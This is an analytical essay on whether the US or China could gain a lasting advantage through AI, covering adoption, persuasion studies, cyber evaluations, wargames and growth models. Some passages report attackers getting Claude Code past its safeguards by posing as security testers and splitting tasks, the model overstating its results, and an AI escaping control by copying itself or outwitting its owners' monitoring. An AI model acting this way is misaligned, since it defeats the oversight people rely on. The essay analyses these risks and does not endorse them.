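Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments worry too much about who is first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which he discusses in interviews with The Wire China and in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he disputes the view that a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting the profits while its monopoly lasts. He focuses on general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving for decades, find uses in almost every industry and depend on many other inventions. He argues that their benefits come slowly and go to the country that adopts them most widely.

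Ding compares three industrial revolutions. He credits Britain's rise in the first more to the spread of iron machinery, and the many mechanics who could build and adapt it, than to cotton mills. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American factories. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but it did not overtake the United States, despite what many Americans expected, and American businesses adopted computers more widely. In each case, he argues, the winner was better at training large numbers of ordinary engineers in the new technology and at connecting them with the researchers at its frontier.

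Three cases are a small sample, and Japan's growth also slowed because a huge property and share bubble burst. Ding's theory is about productivity over decades, so it cannot rule out a lead that decides a war in a few months. It also assumes that people are the ones who adopt new technology. If AI systems came to do most AI research, an early lead might help produce a larger one. Still, his argument fits Britain's failure with the aircraft carrier.

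### Which country uses AI more

If Ding is right, how widely each country uses AI matters most, and experts disagree about which country is ahead. In October 2026 Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister and a specialist on China, said that China was many steps ahead in bringing AI into the real economy. An article in Foreign Affairs that November, which the news site Minval published in Russian, argues that the United States has the decisive advantage.

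The article bases its case on what companies and hospitals already had before AI arrived. American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times larger. When DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, Chinese hospitals and local governments installed its models mostly on machines that were not connected to the rest of their software. Some small hospitals had no systems for collecting the necessary data, and many rural ones still keep patients' records on paper, whereas 95 per cent of American doctors use electronic records. The article also counts 150 universities in the United States and 38 in China with at least one researcher who has published at a leading AI conference.

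Much of this evidence is old or indirect. The article's international ranking of cloud services dates from 2022, and its figures on joint research by universities and companies cover 2015 to 2019. Both measure how ready a country is to adopt AI, and a country can adopt a technology quickly, as Meiji Japan did.

Surveys measure AI use directly, but their results conflict. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites McKinsey's finding of March 2025 that 56 per cent of respondents in Greater China and 57 per cent in North America used AI, while 25 per cent in Greater China and 15 per cent in North America used it regularly for work. In November 2025 Microsoft estimated that 26.3 per cent of working-age Americans and 15.4 per cent of working-age Chinese used AI, or about 58 million and 150 million people. The share of people using AI matters more for productivity, and the total number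 matters more for the size of the market.

The two sides also disagree about what to conclude from OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer and was a sensation in China in early 2026. CFR's *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* takes it as a sign that China is ahead in deploying agents, and quotes OpenClaw's inventor, Peter Steinberger, as saying that some American companies might fire people for using it and many Chinese ones for not using it. The Foreign Affairs article says the enthusiasm soon faded because the program had security holes and did not work well enough.

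Rankings of the most used models are weaker evidence still. QOSHE's *How China Is Winning the Global AI Race* (2026) notes that Kimi K2.6 led the OpenRouter list for two weeks that spring. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models, so its list leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly. The list is better evidence of demand for cheap models, which matter most to countries without frontier AI of their own. China also installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the Stanford figures in CIW, but most factory robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI. The United States probably leads in office work, where the AI of 2026 is most useful. China's strength in manufacturing will matter more if AI becomes good at controlling machines.

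### One race or several

The American government acts as though there were a single race. Its AI plan of July 2025 is called "Winning the AI Race" and, in Kahl's summary, holds that whichever country dominates AI will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gave a more careful version in a January 2025 essay defending the chip controls. He argued that if China could not get millions of chips, the United States and its allies might for a time be the only ones with the most powerful models, and that this lead might become lasting because AI can help to build better AI.

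By September 2026 Amodei was more worried about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he called for AI companies to coordinate how fast they advance and for governments to cooperate globally. That month Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and in October he appointed Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

*How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, December 2026) accepts that American discoveries will spread quickly to rivals. It urges Washington to use the short time before they do to build lasting military and economic strength. But a lead of six or eight months in AI is less time than most armed forces need to adopt a new technology, whereas the atomic monopoly lasted four years.

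Kahl describes the AI competition as several contests rather than a race with a single finish line. The United States and China compete over the best models, over chips and data centres, over whose technology and standards other countries use, and over putting AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. An advantage in one contest does not automatically carry over to the others, so he expects "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which each country leads in some of them. A commentator quoted by the Lowy Institute also doubts that any superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and prefers to speak of winning "the AI future".

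They disagree with the racers about how much a better model helps in the other contests. If a frontier model could design better chips and robots and run factories, a lead in models would bring a lead in those too. So far the contests have stayed largely separate. American companies have led in models since 2023, while China has kept installing about nine times as many industrial robots a year as the United States. Kahl therefore describes the present well, but his argument does not rule out that a much more capable system could change it.

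Segal thinks the answer depends on the technology. Many leaders of AI companies think that adding computing power and data will keep improving models, and that superintelligence, which would transform world politics, could arrive within three to five years. Other researchers doubt this. Segal thinks that if advanced models also speed up their own development, countries outside the leading group might never catch up.

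He also questions whether the lead belongs to the United States at all. Private investment in AI there was over $109 billion in 2024, while the government spent about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The companies understand the models better than any official, and they do not always agree to what the government wants. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over using its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces were using Anthropic's Claude in operations in Iran.

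## What AI systems have done against human opponents

The tests that rank models mostly compare one model with another. A lead gives power over a rival only if the technology also works against people who are trying to resist it. The evidence on that question is good for persuasion, partial for hacking, and thin for strategy and war.

### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a stranger for about 14 minutes and rated it again. They did not know whether the stranger was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect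 against the change in that group's ratings.

The 56 human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations.

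| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI won by speed. It answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours, letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points, but when the researchers limited the AI to a debater's length and pace, it did no better than they did.

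Speed mattered because it let the AI make about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with 12 when it was slowed down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of the claims were false. The experiment therefore shows that making many claims, some of them false, changes opinion more than skilled advocacy does. It is weaker evidence that AI is especially good at manipulation.

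The rules also slowed the humans down by barring them from pasting in prepared text or typing while their partner was writing. A real campaign office would not accept these limits, although an AI might well now write the text its staff pasted in.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with less than 7 pence for talking to a canvasser. The canvassers could not use their voices or faces, which much of their skill may depend on, and a pound is a small sum to give away.

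The effects faded quickly. When the researchers questioned the participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinion among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their participants had volunteered for paid conversations with strangers. People who would refuse such a conversation, or who already trust someone on the other side, may be harder to persuade.

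### Hacking

In "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack on which Kimi K3 trailed the best American models, a model has to work by itself from exploring a company's network to controlling all of it. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, finished three of its first ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. According to AISI, a newer version finished six of ten. It also finished three of ten attempts at a second network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before. Six successes in only ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 25% to almost 90%.

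AI hacking ability has improved faster than AISI expected. AISI tracks the longest hacking task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the revised trend, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

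These networks are much easier targets than a well-run organisation's. The model starts with access to the network and explicit instructions to attack it. AISI notes that the networks have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Defenders could greatly reduce a model's chance of success. Suppose a model completes a 32-step attack 60 per cent of the time when undefended. If a defender has an independent 5 per cent chance of stopping it at each step, its success rate falls to about 12 per cent. An attacker who tried 20 companies defended this way would still have about a 90 per cent chance of taking over at least one. That is good enough for a criminal who can rob whichever company is weakest, but it doesn't help a state that wants to shut down one particular power grid.

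The best-documented attack on real targets is a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and described that November. A group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. The operators told the model it was running defensive tests for a security firm, and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in for only a handful of important decisions.

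The model sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could verify, and some security researchers doubted that the attack went much beyond what existing tools could do. Other cases may have gone unnoticed. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) points to a commentary arguing that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack used new AI abilities or ordinary methods.

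### Forecasting and strategy

Outwitting a rival also requires predicting what it will do. In the summer of 2025 an AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament that scores entrants on the probabilities they give for dozens of future events. That is a strong result against hobby forecasters, some of whom are very good. However, a tournament rewards reading the news and promptly revising many forecasts, which a machine can do all day. The questions also concern public events, where the people involved are not trying to fool the forecasters. It is harder for a general to predict an opponent who hides tanks and leaks false plans.

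Games in which opponents bluff are closer to real conflict. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal, against people online. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than once. But researchers who later studied about two dozen games between Cicero and people concluded that it won mainly by choosing better moves and was still poor at deceiving and persuading. Diplomacy also has fixed rules and a small map, and every player can see all the pieces.

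Wargames with language models reveal more about how aggressively the models act than about how well they play. In one study, language models and 214 national security experts responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Their choices broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them considerably. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three commercial models play one another as leaders of nuclear powers. At least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the 21 games, and none ever surrendered. The games had no real casualties, so the results may not predict what the models would advise in a real crisis. Because the models played only each other, the results also can't show whether one would beat a human government.

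### AI in war, 2025 and 2026

Generous, Cook and Pruet, three researchers associated with the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (November 2025) that they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They found little comfort in this, because a country that made such a breakthrough would try to keep it secret. They also complained that American forces could hardly use the most powerful models for important defence work because they lacked suitable computers and quick procurement.

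In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces using Claude in Iran, said that AI tools had reduced some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that people still made the final decisions on what to shoot. His statement is official, but he was defending his own command's methods, and speed does not show how many targets the tools identified correctly or how many the Americans would have found anyway. Iranian missiles meanwhile destroyed an E-3 Sentry, a radar aircraft worth about 300 million dollars, and hit five tanker aircraft at American bases. The United States has only 15 Sentries left.

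In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a think tank in Washington, reported that in Ukraine, software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight raises its chance of hitting its target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At those rates, a target that used to take five to ten drones would take one or two. The software helps because the drone can finish its flight without its pilot's signal, so jamming that signal no longer stops it. The figures rely heavily on people involved in building and using the drones, so they may overstate the improvement. Even so, this is a plausible case of AI substantially improving a weapon, though the drones still need to be built in the millions.

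### From winning a test to ruling a rival

Weisiger argues that even a perfect strategist would often lose to a competent enemy, because armies learn to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can use either of two mountain passes and the defender can guard only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, even the best attacker will meet the guards half the time. Weisiger's historical example is the German attack on France in 1940, which deceived the French and British about where the main blow would fall. If they had realised sooner, they could have encircled the attackers. An AI might identify the best gamble available and still lose.

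This argument works well against an attacker who tries to predict where the guards will go, but less well against one who can watch them. Once the guards march to their pass, an attacker with better sensors can see them, and randomness no longer helps. American forces in Iraq in 1991 benefited from that kind of advantage. Weisiger thinks hiding would still be easier than finding, at least for nuclear weapons, and that a single surviving missile could do intolerable damage.

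Defenders can use AI too. A company that runs a good model on its own software can find and fix security holes before attackers find them. The best American and Chinese models are perhaps half a year apart, so neither country's defenders are far from the frontier. Weisiger adds that no AI can reliably reach a computer with no outside connection, and that Russia has not disabled Ukraine by hacking despite strong reasons to try.

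But some defences are slow to change. Generous and colleagues point out that construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class is meant to serve until late in the century. If an AI discovered how to detect such submarines, a software update could not hide them again.

They also explain why a discovery like this might cost little. A team of six experts might cost a million dollars for each promising idea about how to break a code. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, or well under a dollar each. AI would be worth trying even if each of its ideas were a million times less likely to work than one of the experts'. This holds only where checking an answer takes few resources, as it does for codes. Testing a new missile or aircraft still takes materials, workshops and time.

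A government can also resist persuasion by refusing to listen. Moctezuma and Atahualpa let the Spaniards come close enough to seize them, but a modern cabinet that suspects a rival's AI wrote a proposal can ignore it or use its own AI to rebut it. Weisiger doubts that any message could make officials, soldiers or citizens act against their core interests, and expects people who recognise foreign AI propaganda to resist more stubbornly.

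Voters are easier to reach than cabinets, but the effect on them is still small. In the persuasion experiments, an effect of 1.9 points remained after several months. If that means 1.9 per cent of the people contacted changed their vote, a campaign that held a 14-minute conversation with a tenth of the electorate would move about 0.2 per cent of the vote. That could decide a very close election, but it is far from control of a country. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but nobody has tested this yet.

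Ben Zweibelson takes the opposite view. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by Marine Corps University Press, he expects AI to exceed human ability within a decade and thinks ordinary military frameworks could not contain or manage it. Tests of current systems cannot refute this forecast. Weisiger's case relies partly on the odd failures of today's AI, which a better system might not have. Weisiger's points about factories, hidden missiles and stubborn populations do not depend on those failures, so they are harder to dismiss.

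### Five ways AGI could shift power

Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists. It argues that neither the United States nor China would automatically dominate by building it. The state would have to use AGI for particular valuable tasks, at a lower cost than other ways of doing them, and turn the results into wealth, power and influence. The paper warns that this would sometimes fail. The oven in the opening section similarly baked faster but sold no more bread.

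CNAS identifies five ways AGI could change the balance between the two countries, the most familiar of which is faster economic growth. RAND, for example, has modelled a world where AI agents do tasks at least as well as people and can copy themselves, so a country could add workers by adding computers. But CFR notes that the countries that lead in frontier models will not necessarily gain the most economically.

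Another mechanism is influence over the world's information. If people in many countries got their news and advice from one country's AI system, the system's developers could decide which positions it argued for, a danger Hackenburg and colleagues also raise. According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, Stokes gives advanced cyberattack tools as an example of new military capabilities.

The other two mechanisms could easily hurt the leading country. One is a large-scale loss of control, such as an AI copying itself to outside computers where its owner cannot shut it down. The other is the political effect of AGI at home and abroad. If AGI put millions of people out of work, for instance, the leading country might become too divided to use its advantage.

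CNAS itself describes these mechanisms as informed speculation, but they correct the habit of treating AGI as a prize to be won. CNAS doubts that AGI would necessarily arrive in a single event that outsiders could observe. It also finds that AGI matters less to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley's, though it is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), China's current five-year plan mentions only exploring paths towards AGI, and the country is investing heavily in robots, which some researchers see as another route to general intelligence.

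Loss of control also raises a more basic objection to the idea of a country winning through AI. A system able to outwit foreign governments might also outwit its owners, and the AI itself would then be the dominant party. Generous and colleagues treat an AI outside human control as a possible threat on the scale of a hostile state, and think it might be impossible to deter. Those who expect AI to stay under control reply that its owners, unlike foreign governments, can train it, test it thousands of times, watch what it does, set other AI systems to check its work and cut off its computers. The reply is strong as long as the owners keep doing these things and the checks are hard to fool. It gets weaker as they hand over more decisions. Owners are also more exposed to being outwitted because they talk to the system every day, which a foreign government can refuse to do.

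## Whether one country could pull away for good

The best American AI models are perhaps half a year ahead of the best Chinese ones. Much longer leads have ended before, including the quarter of a century when the United States was almost the only country with guided weapons. People who expect AI to be different point to feedback. AI that helps with research makes the next AI better, and a country that earns more from AI can buy more chips, data centres and robots. If the feedback is strong enough, a small lead will widen by itself until the follower can no longer catch up.

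### What a lead of months could be worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the boldest version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and produce superintelligence. A country with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and could make a century of military progress in less than ten years. He thinks a lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq in 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months, he thinks a lead of months might be enough. The leader could perhaps shut down its rival's forces by hacking, even before building many new weapons.

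A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal speed. At that rate, a lead of two to three years would be worth 20 to 30 years of normal progress, and a lead of half a year would be worth five. For today's American lead of half a year to be worth as much as the lead over Iraq, military technology would have to advance at 40 to 60 times its normal speed, and the leader would have to build the new weapons within that half year.

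The Gulf War is weaker evidence than Aschenbrenner suggests. He writes that the coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers and had 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Mueller gives far lower figures for both the size of the Iraqi army and its dead, and Biddle's simulations suggest that the one-sided result also depended on Iraqi mistakes. The war does show that an army with a large technological lead can destroy one that makes such mistakes.

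Aschenbrenner also doubts that the United States can keep its lead. He thinks American laboratories are so badly protected that China could steal their methods or trained models. With a copy of an automated AI researcher, China could start its own rapid improvement, and might overtake the United States by being less cautious. Safety is another reason he wants a long lead. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that it controls its systems, but it would not dare to do so with a lead of only two months.

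### Leads in ideas and leads in time

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that even gradual progress could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He started from Paul Christiano's expectation that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought that on several occasions since 1700 the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier, and gave the example of Germany in 1939 attacking the world of 1910. A lead of three years would then be enough if history ran 10 times faster, and about four months if it ran 100 times faster. He thought a company or government could keep its secrets for that long, since the Soviet Union had spies in the American bomb project and still took four years longer to build a bomb.

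One reader objected that the Germany of 1939 would have run out of fuel in a world that could not supply it. The reader also pointed out that the United States lost in Afghanistan despite a lead of roughly thirty years.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake that his critics had missed, and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If research produces 100 new ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows, the leader is three years ahead. If everyone's research then goes ten times faster, the others can find those 300 ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

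He compared the rivals to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If nine tenths of the acceleration comes from a wind that blows on both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks. The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use.

Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through gradual but fast progress would be almost as hard as stretching one to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century. He still thought a single company could keep such a lead if it produced about 30 per cent of the important research at the start. Christiano, who doubted that a company could, agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

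### Growing faster than everyone else

Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly everything without attacking anyone. Davidson sets aside the possibility that others would use force to stop that country.

Ordinary growth does not let a larger economy pull away from a smaller one. If economies of 60 and 40 both grow by 3 per cent a year, they are ten times larger after 78 years, and the first is still 1.5 times the size of the second. Davidson thinks AGI would change this once it could do physical as well as mental work. A country could then turn its output into more workers by building computers and robots, which would produce more output. Larger economies would therefore grow faster than smaller ones.

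In his simplest version, the growth rate equals a constant *k* multiplied by output. An economy that starts at *Y*0 then has, after *t* years, an output of

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*0 / (1 − *k* × *Y*0 × *t*)

With *k* = 0.0005, the economy of size 60 initially grows 3 per cent a year and the economy of size 40 grows 2 per cent.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
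| 30 | 600 | 100 | 6 |
| 33 | about 6,000 | about 118 | about 51 |

After 33 years the larger economy produces 98 per cent of the total. Four months later its output becomes infinite under the formula, so the formula can only describe a period of growth that ends when technology or resources run out. The smaller economy follows the same curve, reaching every level of output 16 years and eight months after the larger one, just as the second car stays three seconds behind. To dominate for good, the leader has to use that interval to do something the follower cannot undo.

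Davidson then raised four objections to his own argument. One is that countries that trade with each other grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the rest of the world traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. A share of a quarter cannot rise eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold while everyone else's stayed the same, the share would be 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

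No country is self-sufficient either. Without trade, America would have to rediscover everything that the Dutch company ASML knows about making the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of the total would still have more than half, so it could demand terms of trade that let it keep pulling ahead. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, and if output was doubling every year or faster, the loss would not last long. This holds if the losses are equal, but a country that lost its only supplier of an essential machine could easily lose more than countries that still had that supplier.

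Davidson found the spread of technology to other countries the hardest objection to answer. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had developed. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to copy just by announcing it with a graph of how the results improved with more computing. Buyers can take chips and robots apart to learn how they work. To prevent copying, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales, and Americans might dislike growing poorer in order to shut out other democracies.

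He also expects AI companies to want customers abroad because automated thinking is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and physical labor, most of which are outside the United States. American AI might show German workers how to build better robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell the AI, the German factory owners might keep most of the gains.

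The last objection is that people might refuse to join a bloc that leaves others behind, because it would set a precedent for leaving some of them behind later. If 51 of 100 equally rich people left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of it from breaking away. He gives less weight to two other answers, that members might accept the risk or use AI to make binding promises.

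Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on AI chips. A small group that seized power in the United States might also try. He is unsure whether the spread of technology would keep the leader below 90 per cent of world output.

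A country that reached the limits of technology first would eventually see others catch up, but Davidson argues that it could use the interval to claim the resources of space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have a lasting advantage even if everyone later had the same technology. He leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of those resources. If it could not, claiming them would only preserve the dominance it already had.

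### Whether followers could copy in time

Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that copying would be too slow to matter. A rival's engineers would still need months to take a new product apart and learn to make it. If the leader were advancing at 100 times the normal speed, it would make fifty years' worth of normal progress during a six-month delay. Spying would also get harder once AI systems did the research, because few people would know the secrets. He thought even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

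Davidson answered that followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying as much as inventing, since a copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo expected the follower's AI to be far worse. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, a project six months behind at the height of the acceleration does research about a hundred times more slowly than the leader.

Davidson conceded that Germany might then fail to catch up in time, even with Chinese AI. But he expected that software progress would eventually slow, and that Germany would have AI about as good as the leader's years before the build-up of factories ended. Governments could meanwhile tax foreign-owned factories on their soil, and a company like ASML could demand a large share of the profits. Kokotajlo thought the leader could get round ASML by buying it, hacking it or hiring its suppliers.

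Kokotajlo and Davidson's disagreement had narrowed to how quickly robots and factories could multiply once AI had designed better ones. Kokotajlo thinks six months could be long enough for the leader to gain more than half of the world's useful machinery. Davidson thinks nobody can know whether machinery could double in less than three months so soon. China's whole economy took about seven years to double at its fastest. Machines that copy themselves could double much faster, but six months is less than it usually takes to build an ordinary factory.

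### One company against the world

Davidson thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow everyone else, but he calls it surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might get by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before a rival caught up. Davidson estimates that this capital is worth about $400 trillion worldwide.

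If the company started with $1 trillion of capital and had nine months, that capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that machinery would take about a year to double soon after AGI. At that rate the company would need nearly nine years. He later added that he had underestimated the AI the company might have by then, which makes faster doubling more plausible.

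A company has an advantage over a country because its management can refuse sales that would help rivals, while a government has to restrain many competing businesses. But the company's government would have strong reasons to step in, since factories on that scale could also make weapons.

### A model of two rivals

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2026) modeled the disagreement about diffusion mathematically. He uses "decisive economic advantage" for a regime in which a lead reinforces itself and the income gap widens until nothing the follower can realistically do will restore the balance. The term does not mean that the leader can give the follower orders, and Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would bring political or military control.

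His model has a leader and a follower, which may be countries or blocs. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI (*x*), in how widely they use it (*u*) and in their hardware for running it (*h*). Once any head start has faded, the gaps change each year roughly as follows:

- change in *x* = *βu* − *ax*
- change in *u* = *ρx* − *bu*
- change in *h* = *μy* − *ch*

*a*, *b* and *c* are the rates at which copying and catch-up investment shrink the gaps. The other terms describe feedback. Wider use of AI produces experience that improves it (*β*), better AI gets used more (*ρ*), and a larger income gap (*y*) pays for more hardware (*μ*). Income depends on both the quality of AI and its use. If the gap in use exceeds the gap in hardware, the shortage of hardware reduces it, and the AI improves only through the use that the hardware allows.

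All gaps are logarithms, so 0.1 means the leader is about 10 per cent ahead. Suppose it is ahead by that much in both quality and use. If *a* is 0.25 and *β* is 0.05, copying narrows the quality gap by 0.025 a year and experience widens it by only 0.005, so the gap shrinks. If *a* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.9, copying narrows it by 0.02 and experience widens it by 0.09, so it grows.

When hardware is plentiful, the lead fades if *a* × *b* is larger than *β* × *ρ*, and otherwise it grows. When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, the comparison is between *a* × (*c* − *μ*) and *β* × *μ*. The table applies both tests to Sytsma's three illustrative sets of values. Each cell shows the feedback on the left and the catch-up force on the right.

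| Illustration | Hardware plentiful | Hardware scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall: leads fade fast, little learning from use | 0.005 < 0.0625, gap shrinks | 0.0005 < 0.06, gap shrinks |
| Stable gap: moderate values | 0.08 > 0.0225, gap grows | 0.01 < 0.015, gap shrinks |
| Development flywheel: leads fade fast, very strong learning from use | 0.81 > 0.04, gap grows | 0.09 > 0.02, gap grows |

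In the stable-gap case, only the shortage of hardware keeps the leader from pulling away. But a shortage can also protect the leader if the leader puts enough of its extra income into chips and data centres. The follower, being poorer, then stays short of hardware, which keeps it poorer.

Sytsma models an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up its own improvement, by making *a* negative, so that the quality gap grows by itself. The lead then widens for every combination of the other values he considered.

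### Four thousand simulated contests

Most of these quantities have no historical precedent, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing each value at random from a wide range. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and followed both sides for twenty years. In 2,024 of the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If the two start equal, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to reach that ratio over the twenty years.

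The gap closed in about a fifth of the runs, and in the rest the leader pulled away more slowly. Longer head starts made extreme gaps more common. When investment responded quickly, 46 per cent of the runs with a three-month head start reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 62 per cent of those with a 24-month head start. The share of runs in which the follower caught up hardly changed.

These figures depend on a range that Sytsma chose, so it would be a mistake to read them as the odds of one country dominating. He drew the rate at which a quality gap changes by itself from between −0.30 and 0.50. Any rate above zero is an intelligence explosion, so his range produced one in about 2,500 runs, of which 1,942 reached a 100-fold gap. In the other 1,500 or so, the follower caught up more than half the time. Only 82 of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, 80 of them through the reinvestment of income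 in hardware. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but gives an intelligence explosion one chance in ten should expect a 100-fold gap about 13 per cent of the time, not 51.

In Sytsma's short summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, extreme gaps took a median of about ten years to appear with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an intelligence explosion took only three years.

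He then let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer. One policy, which he calls full-stack denial, combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures to slow the leader's construction of hardware. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap, its strong form prevented the gap in 93 per cent of those without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of those with one. The other policy uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Its strong form prevented the gap in 19 per cent of the runs without an intelligence explosion and in fewer than 1 per cent of those with one.

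Acting earlier helped more than acting more forcefully, because the gap was smaller and less feedback was driving it. Early, strong denial prevented a 100-fold gap in about a quarter of the runs with an intelligence explosion, twice as many as when the follower waited for a fivefold gap. But a follower may be unable to deny anything to a leader that controls the chip supply. Today the leader imposes chip controls on the follower, which would tend to widen the gap.

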